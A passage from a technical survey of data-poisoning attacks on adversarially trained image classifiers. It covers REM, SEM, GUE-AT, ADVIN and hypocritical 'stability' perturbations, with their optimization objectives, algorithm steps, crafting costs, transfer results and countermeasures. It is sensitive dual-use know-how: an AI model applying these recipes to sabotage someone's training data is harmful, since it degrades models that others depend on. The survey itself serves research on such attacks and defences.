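Step 3 requires the gradient of a maximum, which is awkward to compute. Changing the noise $p$ affects the loss directly, but it also changes which perturbation $\delta$ is the most damaging. There is no formula for that perturbation, so standard software can't differentiate through it. Fu and colleagues first find a perturbation $\delta^*$ with PGD, then hold it fixed and differentiate only with respect to the noise:

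$$\nabla_p \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_s} L(f_\theta(x+p+\delta), y) \;\approx\; \nabla_p L(f_\theta(x+p+\delta^*), y)$$

Holding $\delta^*$ fixed would give the exact gradient with respect to $p$ if $\delta^*$ were the only true maximum. Near a maximum, the small adjustment that $\delta$ would make in response to a small change in $p$ has almost no effect on the loss, so the attacker can ignore it. The general result is Danskin's theorem. Since PGD finds only an approximate maximum, the gradient is approximate too.

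### Averaging over image transformations

The refinement deals with data augmentation, the small random changes that learners routinely make to training images. In these experiments, the learner pads each CIFAR-10 image by four pixels on every side, cuts out a random 32-by-32 window and sometimes flips it. This can shift the attacker's noise pattern by several pixels or mirror it.

Fu and colleagues look for noise that works on average over these transformations, using a technique called expectation over transformation, which other researchers had developed to make adversarial examples more stable. If $T$ is the distribution of transformations $t$, the attacker now solves

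$$\min_{\|p\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_s} L(f_\theta(t(x+p)+\delta), y)$$

for each image. The learner's perturbation comes after the transformation, as it does in real training. At every noise step, the attacker draws five transformations, attacks each transformed image separately and averages the five gradients.

Without this averaging, REM doesn't work against adversarial training at all. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for noise with a simulated radius of 4/255:

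| Training radius | Clean data | REM with averaging | REM without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.66% | 27.09% | 18.55% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 30.69% | 91.76% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 48.16% | 89.41% |

Fu and colleagues attribute this to the noise's fragility under minor transformations, but the first row complicates that explanation. The learner also cropped and flipped images in standard training, where the noise made without averaging did more damage than the noise made with it. The noise made without averaging fails only when the learner combines transformations with adversarial perturbations. Perhaps a shift of a few pixels weakens it enough for the learner's perturbation to cancel the rest.

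Averaging doesn't work without the simulated attack either. When Fu and colleagues set the simulated radius to zero but kept the averaging, adversarial training at a radius of 4/255 reached 89.15% test accuracy.

The combination requires a lot of computation. Each of the ten noise steps needs five attacks of ten steps each, plus five gradients for the noise itself. The crafting model therefore needs 550 gradient computations per batch before it is updated, whereas a learner using the same ten-step attack needs 11 per update. Computing REM for CIFAR-10 took 22.6 hours on one GPU, compared with 0.4 hours for error-minimizing noise. For the 100-class ImageNet subset, it took 51.2 hours on four GPUs. *CUDA* (2023), which proposes a poison that requires no crafting model, criticizes this amount of computation and adds that the attacker has to train a new network for every dataset.

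### Results when the radii match and when they don't

Fu and colleagues tested REM with several simulated radii against learners with several training radii. The poison radius was 8/255 throughout, and both the crafting model and the learner's network were ResNet-18s. These are the clean accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training radius | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | REM, simulated 1/255 | REM, simulated 2/255 | REM, simulated 3/255 | REM, simulated 4/255 |
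|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66% | 13.20% | 13.05% | 20.60% | 20.67% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 14.28% | 22.60% | 25.11% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 29.78% | 25.41% | 27.29% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 73.08% | 46.18% | 30.85% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 86.34% | 75.14% | 47.51% | 48.16% |

When a learner trains adversarially with a radius of 4/255, error-minimizing noise lowers its accuracy by less than one point, and REM with the same simulated radius lowers it by 41 points.

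Guessing the learner's radius too low is much worse for the attacker than guessing too high. Noise made for a radius of 1/255 is nearly useless against a learner who trains at 4/255, who reaches 86.34% accuracy. Noise made for 4/255 still limits a learner who trains at 1/255 to 28.21%, compared with 14.28% for noise made for that radius. Fu and colleagues therefore advise setting the simulated radius to half the poison radius, whatever radius the learner is likely to use.

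Results on CIFAR-100 were similar, except that error-minimizing noise failed at an even smaller training radius. A learner trained at 1/255 reached 71.47% accuracy with that noise, almost the same as the 71.90% on clean data. At a training radius of 4/255, REM noise made with a simulated radius of 4/255 limited accuracy to 27.10%, compared with 64.50% on clean data. Underestimating the learner's radius weakened REM more here, since noise made for 2/255 let the same learner reach 61.88%. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy at 4/255 was 66.62% on clean data, 63.40% with error-minimizing noise and 41.66% with REM.

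An attacker who can tolerate more visible noise can resist larger training radii. Fu and colleagues doubled all three radii, to 16/255 for the poison and 8/255 for both simulated and actual training. REM lowered accuracy from 84.79% to 36.37% on CIFAR-10, from 58.27% to 23.29% on CIFAR-100, and from 53.12% to 26.64% on the ImageNet subset. Ordinary error-minimizing noise lowered accuracy to 64.71% in the same CIFAR-10 experiment. Huang and colleagues had found a much smaller effect with even larger noise, so the effect of enlarging the noise seems to depend on how the attacker computes that noise.

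Fu and colleagues also tested simple countermeasures against this larger noise. Training in an ℓ2 ball of radius 100/255 instead of an ℓ∞ ball gave 62.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.91% on clean data. Blurring was more effective at a training radius of 8/255. When the learner replaced each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 neighbourhood before training, accuracy on REM rose from 36.37% to 68.70%, six points below the 74.74% that clean images gave with the same blur. At a training radius of 2/255, blurred REM images still gave only 28.60%.

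The attacker had averaged over crops and flips but not over blurs. An attacker could presumably include blurs, but has to choose the transformations before releasing the data, while the learner can try new ones afterwards.

### Transfer to other networks

The attacker usually doesn't know which network the learner will use. Fu and colleagues computed REM with a ResNet-18 and then trained five networks on it at 4/255, again with a poison radius of 8/255:

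| Learner's network | Clean data | REM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 87.51% | 65.23% |
| ResNet-18 | 89.51% | 48.16% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.79% | 40.65% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 91.21% | 48.39% |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.27% | 81.48% |

The noise transfers very well to the larger ResNets and moderately well to the older VGG-16. DenseNet-121, in which every layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, is almost unaffected. On CIFAR-100, it scored 54.48% with REM and 53.73% with clean data.

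The cause is unclear, though Fu and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-121's own limits may be part of it, since it generalizes worse than the other networks when trained adversarially on clean data. But a network that learns clean images less well isn't necessarily less affected by noise. REM also lowers DenseNet-121's accuracy in some settings. The network reached only 21.87% under standard training in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, and doubling the poison and training radii in Fu and colleagues' tests lowered its accuracy from 75.75% to 58.70%.

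Even one network that resists the noise is a serious weakness for a data owner, because a learner with some clean test images can train several networks and keep the best one. Choosing DenseNet-121 would give 81.48% test accuracy after training on the poisoned images, compared with 48.16% for ResNet-18.

### Stable error-minimizing noise

REM simulates the learner's attack in two places: when the attacker optimizes the noise and when the attacker updates the crafting model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, removed the attack from each place in turn. They used CIFAR-10 with a poison radius of 8/255 and a training radius of 4/255:

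| Attack while optimizing the noise | Attack while training the crafting model | Learner's clean accuracy | Crafting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 46.72% | 22 hours |
| Adversarial | None | 88.28% | 15 hours |
| None | Adversarial | 37.90% | 6 hours |
| Random | Adversarial | 30.26% | 6 hours |

The poison stopped working when the crafting model was not adversarially trained. But dropping the attack from the noise optimization, which accounts for most of the computing, made the poison almost nine points stronger. Replacing the attack with random perturbations added nearly eight more.

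The last row is stable error-minimizing noise (SEM). The attacker trains the crafting model just as in REM, but computes the noise by solving

$$\min_{\|p\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T,\; r} \; L(f_\theta(t(x+p)+r), y)$$

where each value of $r$ is drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_s$. Drawing a random perturbation costs almost nothing, so with the same settings a batch takes about 60 gradient computations instead of about 560.

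Liu, Xu and colleagues report that SEM noise takes 5.78 hours to craft on CIFAR-10, compared with 22.6 hours for REM, which makes SEM 3.9 times faster. The exact speedup is uncertain because Fu and colleagues gave the same 22.6 hours for REM on a different GPU. For the ImageNet subset, Liu, Xu and colleagues list 1.33 hours for SEM and 5.2 hours for REM, a tenth of the REM time that Fu and colleagues reported.

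SEM was also more damaging than REM on all three datasets. With a poison radius of 8/255 and simulated and training radii of 4/255, the clean accuracies were:

| Dataset | Clean data | REM | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 48.16% | 31.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.50% | 27.10% | 20.25% |
| ImageNet subset | 66.62% | 41.66% | 37.82% |

At 2/255, SEM reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 11.49%, barely above random guessing, compared with 25.41% for REM. With a poison radius of 16/255 and a training radius of 8/255, accuracy was 31.57% for SEM and 36.37% for REM.

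The advantage mostly carried over to other networks. On CIFAR-10, SEM lowered the accuracy of VGG-16 to 44.37%, ResNet-50 to 28.89% and the wide ResNet to 31.42%, but DenseNet-121 still reached 77.85%. On CIFAR-100, SEM had almost no effect on VGG-16, which scored 57.11% compared with 57.14% on clean data, although REM had lowered its accuracy to 48.85%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also tested the noise on a small face-recognition task, with ten people and 120 photographs of each. At a training radius of 4/255, accuracy was 50.56% with clean photographs, 11.48% with REM and 11.11% with SEM. Ordinary error-minimizing noise lowered it to 19.72%, so adversarial training did not protect against that noise here as it does on CIFAR-10. The small training set may explain the difference. With only 180 test photographs, the experiment provides little evidence about which poison is best.

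A learner can recover some accuracy by stopping early. Liu, Xu and colleagues stopped training when results on a validation set no longer improved. This made little difference when all the validation images were poisoned, but when half were clean, accuracy on SEM rose from 31.92% to as much as 57.48%.

### Why a less faithful simulation works better

Liu, Xu and colleagues propose that noise optimized against simulated adversarial attacks overfits to them, although one would expect it to do best because the real learner also attacks every image. In their explanation, the crafting model's attacks are too similar, and the noise is tuned to withstand those attacks in particular. Attacks during real training are more varied because the learner's network keeps changing while the noise stays fixed. A two-dimensional plot of the perturbations seems to support this, with REM's simulated attacks bunched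 together and random perturbations closer to those of real training. This is weak evidence, since such plots can distort distances.

They also measured how robust the crafting model and the noise were at different stages of REM's procedure. They scored the crafting model by freezing it and optimizing new noise under attack, and scored the noise by freezing it and training a new model. They treated a low final loss as a sign of robustness. The crafting model's robustness correlated strongly with the damage the poison did (0.96), while the noise's robustness correlated negatively (−0.59). But many things change together as crafting proceeds, so the correlations can't show which of them matters. The experiment that removed the attacks one at a time is better evidence.

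Changing the type of attack in REM produced even larger differences. The learner trained at 4/255 in every case:

| Attack simulated in REM | Learner's clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, as in Fu and colleagues | 48.16% |
| A single gradient step | 40.95% |
| PGD that maximizes the change in the model's prediction | 33.19% |
| PGD with automatically adjusted step sizes | 80.87% |

The automatic version generally finds more damaging perturbations than ordinary PGD, yet it made the poison almost useless, while a crude single step made it more effective. This fits the overfitting hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is that ten noise steps may be too few to find good noise against a strong attack whose output changes after every step. The problem would then be poor optimization rather than a flawed objective. An experiment with many more noise steps could help distinguish the two explanations.

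SEM's noise seems to survive adversarial training mainly because of the model it is crafted on. Random perturbations hardly change a model's score, so SEM's noise is close to ordinary error-minimizing noise computed on an adversarially trained model. Noise can lower such a model's loss only by changing features the model still responds to under attack. Huang and colleagues suggested much the same approach, building the noise from robust features.

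Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, tried to model the learner more faithfully. They treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first by releasing the poison and the learner responds by training on it. Their attack, GUE-AT, trains a network to produce noise for any image it receives. Its objective includes a high loss on clean images after the learner has responded, which REM leaves out. They approximate the learner's response with ten steps of gradient descent.

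They prove that the game has an equilibrium even when the learner uses adversarial training, so there is a poison that does the most damage. The proof assumes only that the network's parameters are bounded and the losses are continuous. It applies to any pair of radii, including those for which Tao and colleagues' theorem guarantees the learner protection, so it does not show how much damage that poison does.

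In practice, the results were mixed. Liu, Wang and Gao ran REM themselves and compared it with GUE-AT on CIFAR-10, with a poison radius of 8/255:

| Simulated radius | Training radius | REM | GUE-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2/255 | 29.75% | 22.27% |
| 2/255 | 4/255 | 74.20% | 60.11% |
| 4/255 | 2/255 | 30.90% | 21.19% |
| 4/255 | 4/255 | 44.91% | 52.79% |

GUE-AT was stronger in three of the four cases but weaker in the last, where the attacker had correctly anticipated a learner at 4/255. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the more faithful objective, because GUE-AT also generates all its noise with a single network, while REM optimizes the noise for each image separately. The REM results in this comparison are close to those of Fu and colleagues, which is independent confirmation.

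An attacker may not need an adversarially trained crafting model. Zhu and colleagues train theirs on poisoned images without adversarial perturbations, and choose noise that makes the network's internal representations of images in the same class more alike. A learner adversarially trained on their poisoned data at radius 4/255 still reached only 31.79% accuracy. REM fails without an adversarially trained crafting model, but its noise minimizes the classification loss, so the same may not be true of noise with a different objective.

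SEM's attacker still needs a reasonable guess at the training radius. Against a CIFAR-10 learner at 4/255, accuracy was 89.30% with a simulated radius of zero, 67.52% with 1/255, 35.63% with 2/255, 62.09% with 3/255 and 31.92% with 4/255. The jump at 3/255 is hard to explain and may mean that the poison's strength varies a good deal between crafting runs. On CIFAR-100 the pattern was regular, with accuracy of 53.68% at a simulated radius of 2/255 and 19.77% at the matching radius.

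Simulating the learner accurately doesn't help if the learner's training radius is too large relative to the poison radius. When Zhu and colleagues retested REM and SEM, both lost most of their effect once the training radius exceeded half the poison radius.

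## Large perturbations that carry another class's robust features

REM and SEM give the learner an easy signal that is missing from clean test images. In 2021, Wang, Wang and Wang instead proposed inducing noise, or ADVIN, which adds features of a wrong class to each training image. Adversarial poisons do this too, but adversarial training removes the features they add. ADVIN's features are meant to survive adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues used a much larger poison radius than usual, 32/255.

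They aimed mainly at robust accuracy, which fell from 51.71% to 0.57% on CIFAR-10 with a training radius of 8/255.

### Three design choices

The obvious way for an attacker to add dog features to a photograph of a cat is to run PGD on the photograph until a crafting model classifies it as a dog. The features PGD adds depend on which features the crafting model uses to classify images.

A model trained in the standard way responds to faint patterns, which the learner's perturbations can erase. Wang and colleagues found that features from such a model had almost no effect on an adversarially trained learner. Features from an adversarially trained crafting model lowered the learner's robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%. Huang and colleagues had suggested this kind of noise but had not tried it.

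Other measurements support the first half of this finding. In 2022, Tao and colleagues adversarially trained networks on four ordinary poisons, with both radii at 8/255. Robust accuracy was between 48.25% and 50.74%, compared with 50.63% on clean data.

The second choice is the target class. ADVIN uses one fixed wrong class for each true class, so every cat image might receive dog features and every dog image horse features. Wang and colleagues also tried using a random wrong class for each image, or the class to which the crafting model assigned the lowest probability, but neither worked.

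Random targets fail because the added features carry little information about the label. With ten classes, about one in nine cats would receive dog features, but so would one in nine ships and one in nine frogs, so added dog features indicate little more than that the image isn't a dog. With fixed targets, dog features are added to every cat image and to no other class, so they predict the label "cat" perfectly. Least-likely targets probably fail for a similar reason. If "truck" is the least likely class for many cats, dogs and deer alike, truck features don't help to tell these animals apart.

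*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* gives much the same explanation for its ImageNet results, where class-targeted poisons did far more damage than untargeted ones. The untargeted attack pushed images into relatively few classes, and a network may ignore features that don't help it separate the labels.

The third choice made the most difference. With fixed targets and a crafting model that had already been adversarially trained, robust accuracy was still 31.4%. It fell to 0.6% when Wang and colleagues instead trained the crafting model from scratch on the poisoned images while computing the poison.

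### The algorithm

Let $g(y)$ be the wrong class assigned to class $y$. In outline, the attacker does the following:

1. Start with a crafting model that has random parameters.
2. Train it adversarially for a short time on the current poisoned images, with their correct labels.
3. Hold the model fixed and move the noise on each image in the direction that lowers the loss for the wrong class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then release the poisoned images with their correct labels.

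Step 3 uses PGD with the sign reversed and the label replaced:

$$p_i \leftarrow \Pi\left(p_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{p} L(f_\theta(x_i+p_i), g(y_i))\right)\right)$$

The alternation resembles that of Huang and colleagues, but they lower the loss for the correct label $y_i$, whereas ADVIN lowers it for $g(y_i)$.

The crafting model trains for less than one full pass over the data and classifies poorly, yet it makes a better poison than a fully trained model. A likely reason is that the learner's network also starts from random parameters and never sees a clean image, so early in training it is closer to a crafting model that is learning from the poison. A crafting model trained on clean images responds to features that the learner's network may never use.

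The noise probably looks different as well. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, computed poisons on a crafting model at different stages of its training. Early on, the noise consisted of broad patches with large differences between the colour channels, and it became progressively finer as training continued. They attribute this to networks learning coarse patterns before detailed ones. They did not test ADVIN, but its crafting model belongs at the early end of this range. Coarse noise would help the attacker, because the learner's network could pick it up before learning much about the shape of a cat.

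### What the model does with a clean dog

Suppose again that every cat image receives dog features and every dog image receives horse features, while all the images keep their correct labels.

If the dog features added to a cat photograph raise one pixel's red value from 120 to 152, a learner with a training radius of 8/255 can lower it only to 144, which leaves three quarters of the change. The learner therefore can't remove the dog features from the cats or the horse features from the dogs. The model can get a low loss, even on the worst perturbations within that radius, by treating dog features as a sign of "cat" and horse features as a sign of "dog". In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model's robust accuracy on the poisoned training images exceeded 95%.

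A clean photograph of a dog lacks the horse features that accompanied every dog in training. It still has the natural dog features, but in training these appeared both in dogs labelled "dog" and, in their added form, in cats labelled "cat", so the model could predict either class. Accuracy on the clean test set was 56.52%, compared with 85.14% after training on clean data.

At test time, an attacker needs only a small change to make the model misclassify a photograph of a dog. By changing each pixel value by up to 8 levels, the attacker can strengthen the dog features in the photograph, which moves the model toward "cat". Of the 10,000 test images, the model classified about 5,650 correctly before the attack and 57 under attack.

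This account assumes that the noise contains real dog features, which may not be true for the final version of ADVIN. A crafting model that has trained for less than one pass over the data has learned little about dogs, so its noise may be closer to an arbitrary colour pattern for each class. The model trained on the poisoned data would then misclassify clean dogs mainly because they lack the pattern it learned to associate with dogs, and a test-time attacker would succeed by adding part of another class's pattern. Both accounts fit the two accuracy figures, but only the first predicts that most misclassified dogs will be labelled as cats.

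Direct evidence supports the first account for ordinary class-targeted poisons and standard training. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* compared a poisoned network's mistakes on clean images with the classes the attacker targeted, and found the same pairs of classes in both. However, that poison was crafted with a fully trained model, so the result may not carry over to ADVIN.

A learner could also miss the gap between training and test results. If the learner validates the model on held-out poisoned images, it will probably do well, because these images contain the same class patterns as the training images. Testing it on a few hundred clean images would reveal the problem.

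### Other learners and other images

The learner can't avoid the damage by dropping adversarial training. Standard training on ADVIN images gave a clean accuracy of 13.1%, close to random guessing.

Wang and colleagues also considered TRADES and MART, two common variants of adversarial training. TRADES trains the model to classify the unperturbed training image correctly and penalizes changes in its prediction within the training radius. MART puts extra weight on images that the model misclassifies. There is little reason to expect either to remove this poison, because both search only within the training radius around the poisoned image and so never train on anything near the clean one. TRADES also directly trains the model to classify the poisoned image itself correctly, which the poison makes easy.

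ADVIN also has to work on networks other than the one used to craft it, which Wang and colleagues tested with other architectures. Features of a wrong class transfer well under standard training. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* computed class-targeted poisons on a ResNet-18 and trained five different networks on them, and all five had clean accuracies between 6% and 8%. One of them was a DenseNet-121, the network that largely resisted REM and SEM at a training radius of 4/255. But the resistance to REM appeared only under adversarial training, so these results don't show how well ADVIN's robust features transfer.

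An attacker could make the noise less visible by confining it to part of the image, and Wang and colleagues tried ADVIN in small patches. Huang and colleagues had earlier placed error-minimizing patches at random positions in CIFAR-10 images, using one pattern per class and a poison radius of 8/255. Under standard training, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, lowered clean accuracy to 19.19%. With a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, accuracy was 87.23%.

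Wang and colleagues also applied ADVIN to a face dataset, as a way for people to protect their photographs. People need such large noise only if a company trains on their photographs adversarially. Against standard training, Huang and colleagues protected 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset with noise of radius 8/255. The trained network recognized these people in only 16% of their clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. Class-targeted adversarial poisons of the same size lowered the recognition rate for protected people to 8%.

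The company could also compare photographs instead of naming the people in them. Huang and colleagues found that a network trained on mostly clean faces could judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, even though it could not name that person. It had learned to compare faces from the photographs of the other 10,525 people. The same would presumably happen if 50 people used ADVIN, since their noise does not change anyone else's photographs.

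### How large is too large?

The most serious objection to ADVIN is the size of its perturbations. Its poison radius of 32/255 is four times both the training radius and the poison radius most papers allow. Tao and colleagues raised this objection in 2022 and described their own setting, in which the two radii are equal, as more realistic. Wen and colleagues likewise call equal radii of 8/255 reasonable.

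Noise as large as 32/255 is hard to hide. Researchers usually treat 8/255 as imperceptible, and Huang and colleagues used up to 16/255 on the larger ImageNet photographs. At 32/255, two neighbouring pixels that both have a red value of 120 can end up at 88 and 152, a difference of 64 levels, or a quarter of the whole range. Smooth noise would be less jarring but could still visibly tint large parts of the image.

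Visible noise matters more for some attackers than for others. Huang and colleagues argue that a protected selfie should have no obvious defects, since its owner still wants to use it as a profile picture. A saboteur runs the risk that someone will inspect the data and notice the noise. If the noise makes a cat resemble a dog even to a person, "cat" may also no longer be a fully correct label. The usual argument that experts can't spot the poison by checking labels therefore gets weaker as the noise grows.

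Perturbation size alone doesn't explain ADVIN's result. Huang and colleagues' error-minimizing noise, three quarters as large, left clean accuracy at 79%, compared with 56.52% for ADVIN. The three design experiments are better evidence, because they show that whether large noise damages robustness depends on the source of the features and the choice of targets.

ADVIN is less effective than REM and SEM at lowering clean accuracy, even though its noise is twice as large. At the same training radius, REM and SEM left clean accuracy at least 20 points lower. The numbers come from different papers, but the gap is too large for small differences in training to explain. ADVIN also eliminates nearly all robust accuracy, which Fu and colleagues did not measure for REM.

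### A learner who trains with a larger radius

ADVIN's effect on clean accuracy depends heavily on the training radius. These are the results of Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with the poison radius fixed at 32/255:

| Training radius | Clean accuracy, clean data | Clean accuracy, ADVIN |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 56.52% |
| 16/255 | 67.94% | 67.36% |

Doubling the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the poison's effect on clean accuracy from 28.6 points to 0.6. Again, a training radius half the poison radius was enough to protect clean accuracy. Tao and colleagues describe ADVIN as harmful to models trained at either radius. Since clean accuracy barely changed at 16/255, the harm there must be mainly to robust accuracy.

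The larger radius itself still lowers the learner's clean accuracy by 17 points compared with training at 8/255 on clean images. A data owner could reasonably count that drop as a success, much as Liu and colleagues do for PIL.

Converting images to greyscale might give the learner a simpler defence. Liu, Zhao and Larson recommend it for removing noise made with barely trained crafting models, because such noise relies on differences between the colour channels. This could help against ADVIN, but greyscale conversion doesn't remove noise that brightens or darkens all three channels together, and a budget of 32/255 allows plenty of such noise.

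### Why ADVIN doesn't contradict the theorem

The theorem that Tao and colleagues proved in 2021 applies only if the training radius is at least as large as the poison radius, and ADVIN does not meet this condition at either training radius in the table. If the radii were equal, the model's robust accuracy of over 95% on the poisoned images would guarantee at least the same accuracy on their clean originals, but there is no such guarantee when the poison radius is 32/255 and the training radius is 8/255.

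In principle, a learner could restore the guarantee for clean accuracy by training at 32/255, or at 40/255 to cover test-time attacks of 8/255 as well. Neither radius is practical with current methods. Huang and colleagues report that adversarial training already has trouble converging at 16/255 and 24/255, even on CIFAR-10. An attacker who doesn't mind visible noise can therefore choose a radius for which the theorem offers no usable protection.

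## Poisons that leave accuracy intact and remove robustness

ADVIN removes almost all of a model's robust accuracy, but it needs noise four times the training radius. It also lowers clean accuracy, which a learner with some clean test images would notice. In 2022, Tao and colleagues introduced the stability attack, which lowers robust accuracy with a poison radius of 8/255, equal to the training radius. A model trained on their poison classifies clean images better than a model trained on clean data. Their 2021 theorem does not rule out this attack, because when the radii are equal the theorem covers only clean accuracy.

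### Pushing each image toward its own label

ADVIN adds features of a wrong class to each image. A stability attack instead strengthens features of the right class. The attacker trains a crafting model, freezes it and looks for the perturbation that most lowers the loss on the correct label:

$$\min_{\|p_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_p} L(f_{\text{craft}}(x_i+p_i), y_i)$$

Tao and colleagues use 100 PGD steps of 0.8 levels each. If cat fur tends to have a faint pattern, the poisoned cat images have a stronger version of it.

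The result is called a hypocritical perturbation, a name that goes back to *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020). That paper describes a "false friend" who perturbs test images so that a bad model passes evaluation. One ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with 90% noisy labels, classified 9.8% of clean test images correctly but 100% of the perturbed ones. When added to training images, the same kind of perturbation makes the model rely on patterns that an attacker can easily reverse later.

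Huang and colleagues solve the same minimization with an undertrained crafting model. Tao and colleagues first train their crafting model adversarially for ten passes over the data, with a small radius of 2/255, and then compute the perturbations.

### The Gaussian model

Tao and colleagues explain the attack with the toy model of strong and weak features described earlier. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the features are

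$$x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2), \qquad x_2, \ldots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, \sigma^2)$$

The first feature is the strong, robust one. The other $d$ are the weak ones, with a much smaller mean $\eta$.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. An adversary with radius $r$ can shift every feature by $r$ against the label. If feature $i$ has mean $m_i y$ and all the weights are positive, the score for the right label after this attack has mean $\sum_i w_i(m_i - r)$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. The classifier is right when this score is positive, so its robust accuracy is

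$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i (m_i - r)}{\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fraction is largest when each weight is proportional to $m_i - r$. If $m_i$ is smaller than $r$, the adversary can reverse the feature, and the best weight for it is zero.

Adversarial training with radius $\varepsilon_t$ therefore shrinks each mean toward zero by $\varepsilon_t$, stopping at zero, and uses the result as the weight. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that this rule, called soft-thresholding, gives the best linear classifier for Gaussian data of this kind.

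With logistic loss and the best standard classifier as the crafting model, the hypocritical perturbation shifts every feature by exactly $\varepsilon_p$ toward the label. This raises the means from $1$ and $\eta$ to $1+\varepsilon_p$ and $\eta+\varepsilon_p$. Adversarial training with the same radius shrinks them back to $1$ and $\eta$. These are the weights of the best standard classifier on clean data, which is accurate but fragile.

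The table shows this for $\eta = 0.01$ and a radius of 0.02 for both the attacker and the learner. It also includes the opposite poison, which shifts every feature away from the label.

| Training data | Mean of the strong feature | Mean of each weak feature | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hypocritical poison | 1.02 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.01 |
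| Opposite poison | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.96 | 0 |

A weight of 0.01 on each weak feature can remove robustness if there are enough weak features. With 30,000 of them and $\sigma = 1/3$, the fragile classifier's score for the right label on clean data has mean $1 + 30{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 4$ and standard deviation $2/3$. Zero is six standard deviations below the mean, so the classifier errs about once in a billion examples. An attack of 0.02 at test time lowers the score by $0.02 \times (1 + 30{,}000 \times 0.01) = 6.02$. The mean is then $-2.02$, three standard deviations below zero, and robust accuracy is about 0.1%.

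The classifier that uses only the strong feature has 99.87% clean accuracy. The same attack lowers its mean score only from 1 to 0.98, so its robust accuracy is about 99.8%.

The learner can't detect the problem from the poisoned data. During training, an attack of 0.02 on the poisoned examples only moves the means back to their clean values, where the fragile classifier is almost perfectly accurate. The learner therefore measures a robust accuracy of nearly 100% on poisoned data, including poisoned examples held out for validation, even though robust accuracy on clean data is 0.1%.

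### Why the opposite poison does no harm here

The opposite poison is the toy version of an adversarial poison. It gives the weak features a mean of −0.01, so a standard classifier assigns them negative weights. On clean data, 30,000 features then count against the right label, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%.

Adversarial training with radius 0.02 gives these features no weight, because their mean of −0.01 is closer to zero than the radius. The strong feature keeps a positive weight, so the learner obtains the robust classifier. Tao and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the attacker and learner use the same radius and it is at least $\eta/2$ and below $1/2$. The weak features would keep some weight if the radius were smaller, and the attacker's and learner's perturbations would together cancel the strong feature if it were larger.

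In this model, the direction of the poison determines which kind of training it harms. A shift away from the label causes standard training to learn incorrectly which label the weak features indicate, while a shift toward the label causes adversarial training to misestimate how reliable those features are.

The proofs cover only linear classifiers and assume that all weak features are equally strong. Features in real images vary widely in strength, so the model predicts the direction of an effect better than its size.

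### Results on real images

Tao and colleagues tested hypocritical perturbations on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 learner and both radii set to 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. Clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, while robust accuracy fell from 46.99% to 35.44%. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of about one point.

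The poison's effects on the real network go in the same directions as in the Gaussian model, but the network loses only about a quarter of its robustness, while the Gaussian model loses all of it. One likely reason is that real networks can also learn from many strong features, which the poison strengthens too.

The pattern was the same on three other datasets. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. The last column gives the results of an adversarial poison computed with the same crafting model.

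| Dataset | Measure | Clean data | Hypocritical poison | Adversarial poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Clean accuracy | 93.95% | 96.06% | 87.50% |
| SVHN | Robust accuracy | 50.50% | 35.43% | 42.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | 56.15% | 62.22% | 52.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust accuracy | 24.30% | 18.74% | 22.71% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Clean accuracy | 49.34% | 55.92% | 49.52% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust accuracy | 18.54% | 12.53% | 16.83% |

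As the theory predicts, the adversarial poison is less harmful to robust accuracy everywhere, but on SVHN it still lowers robust accuracy by eight points and clean accuracy by more than six.

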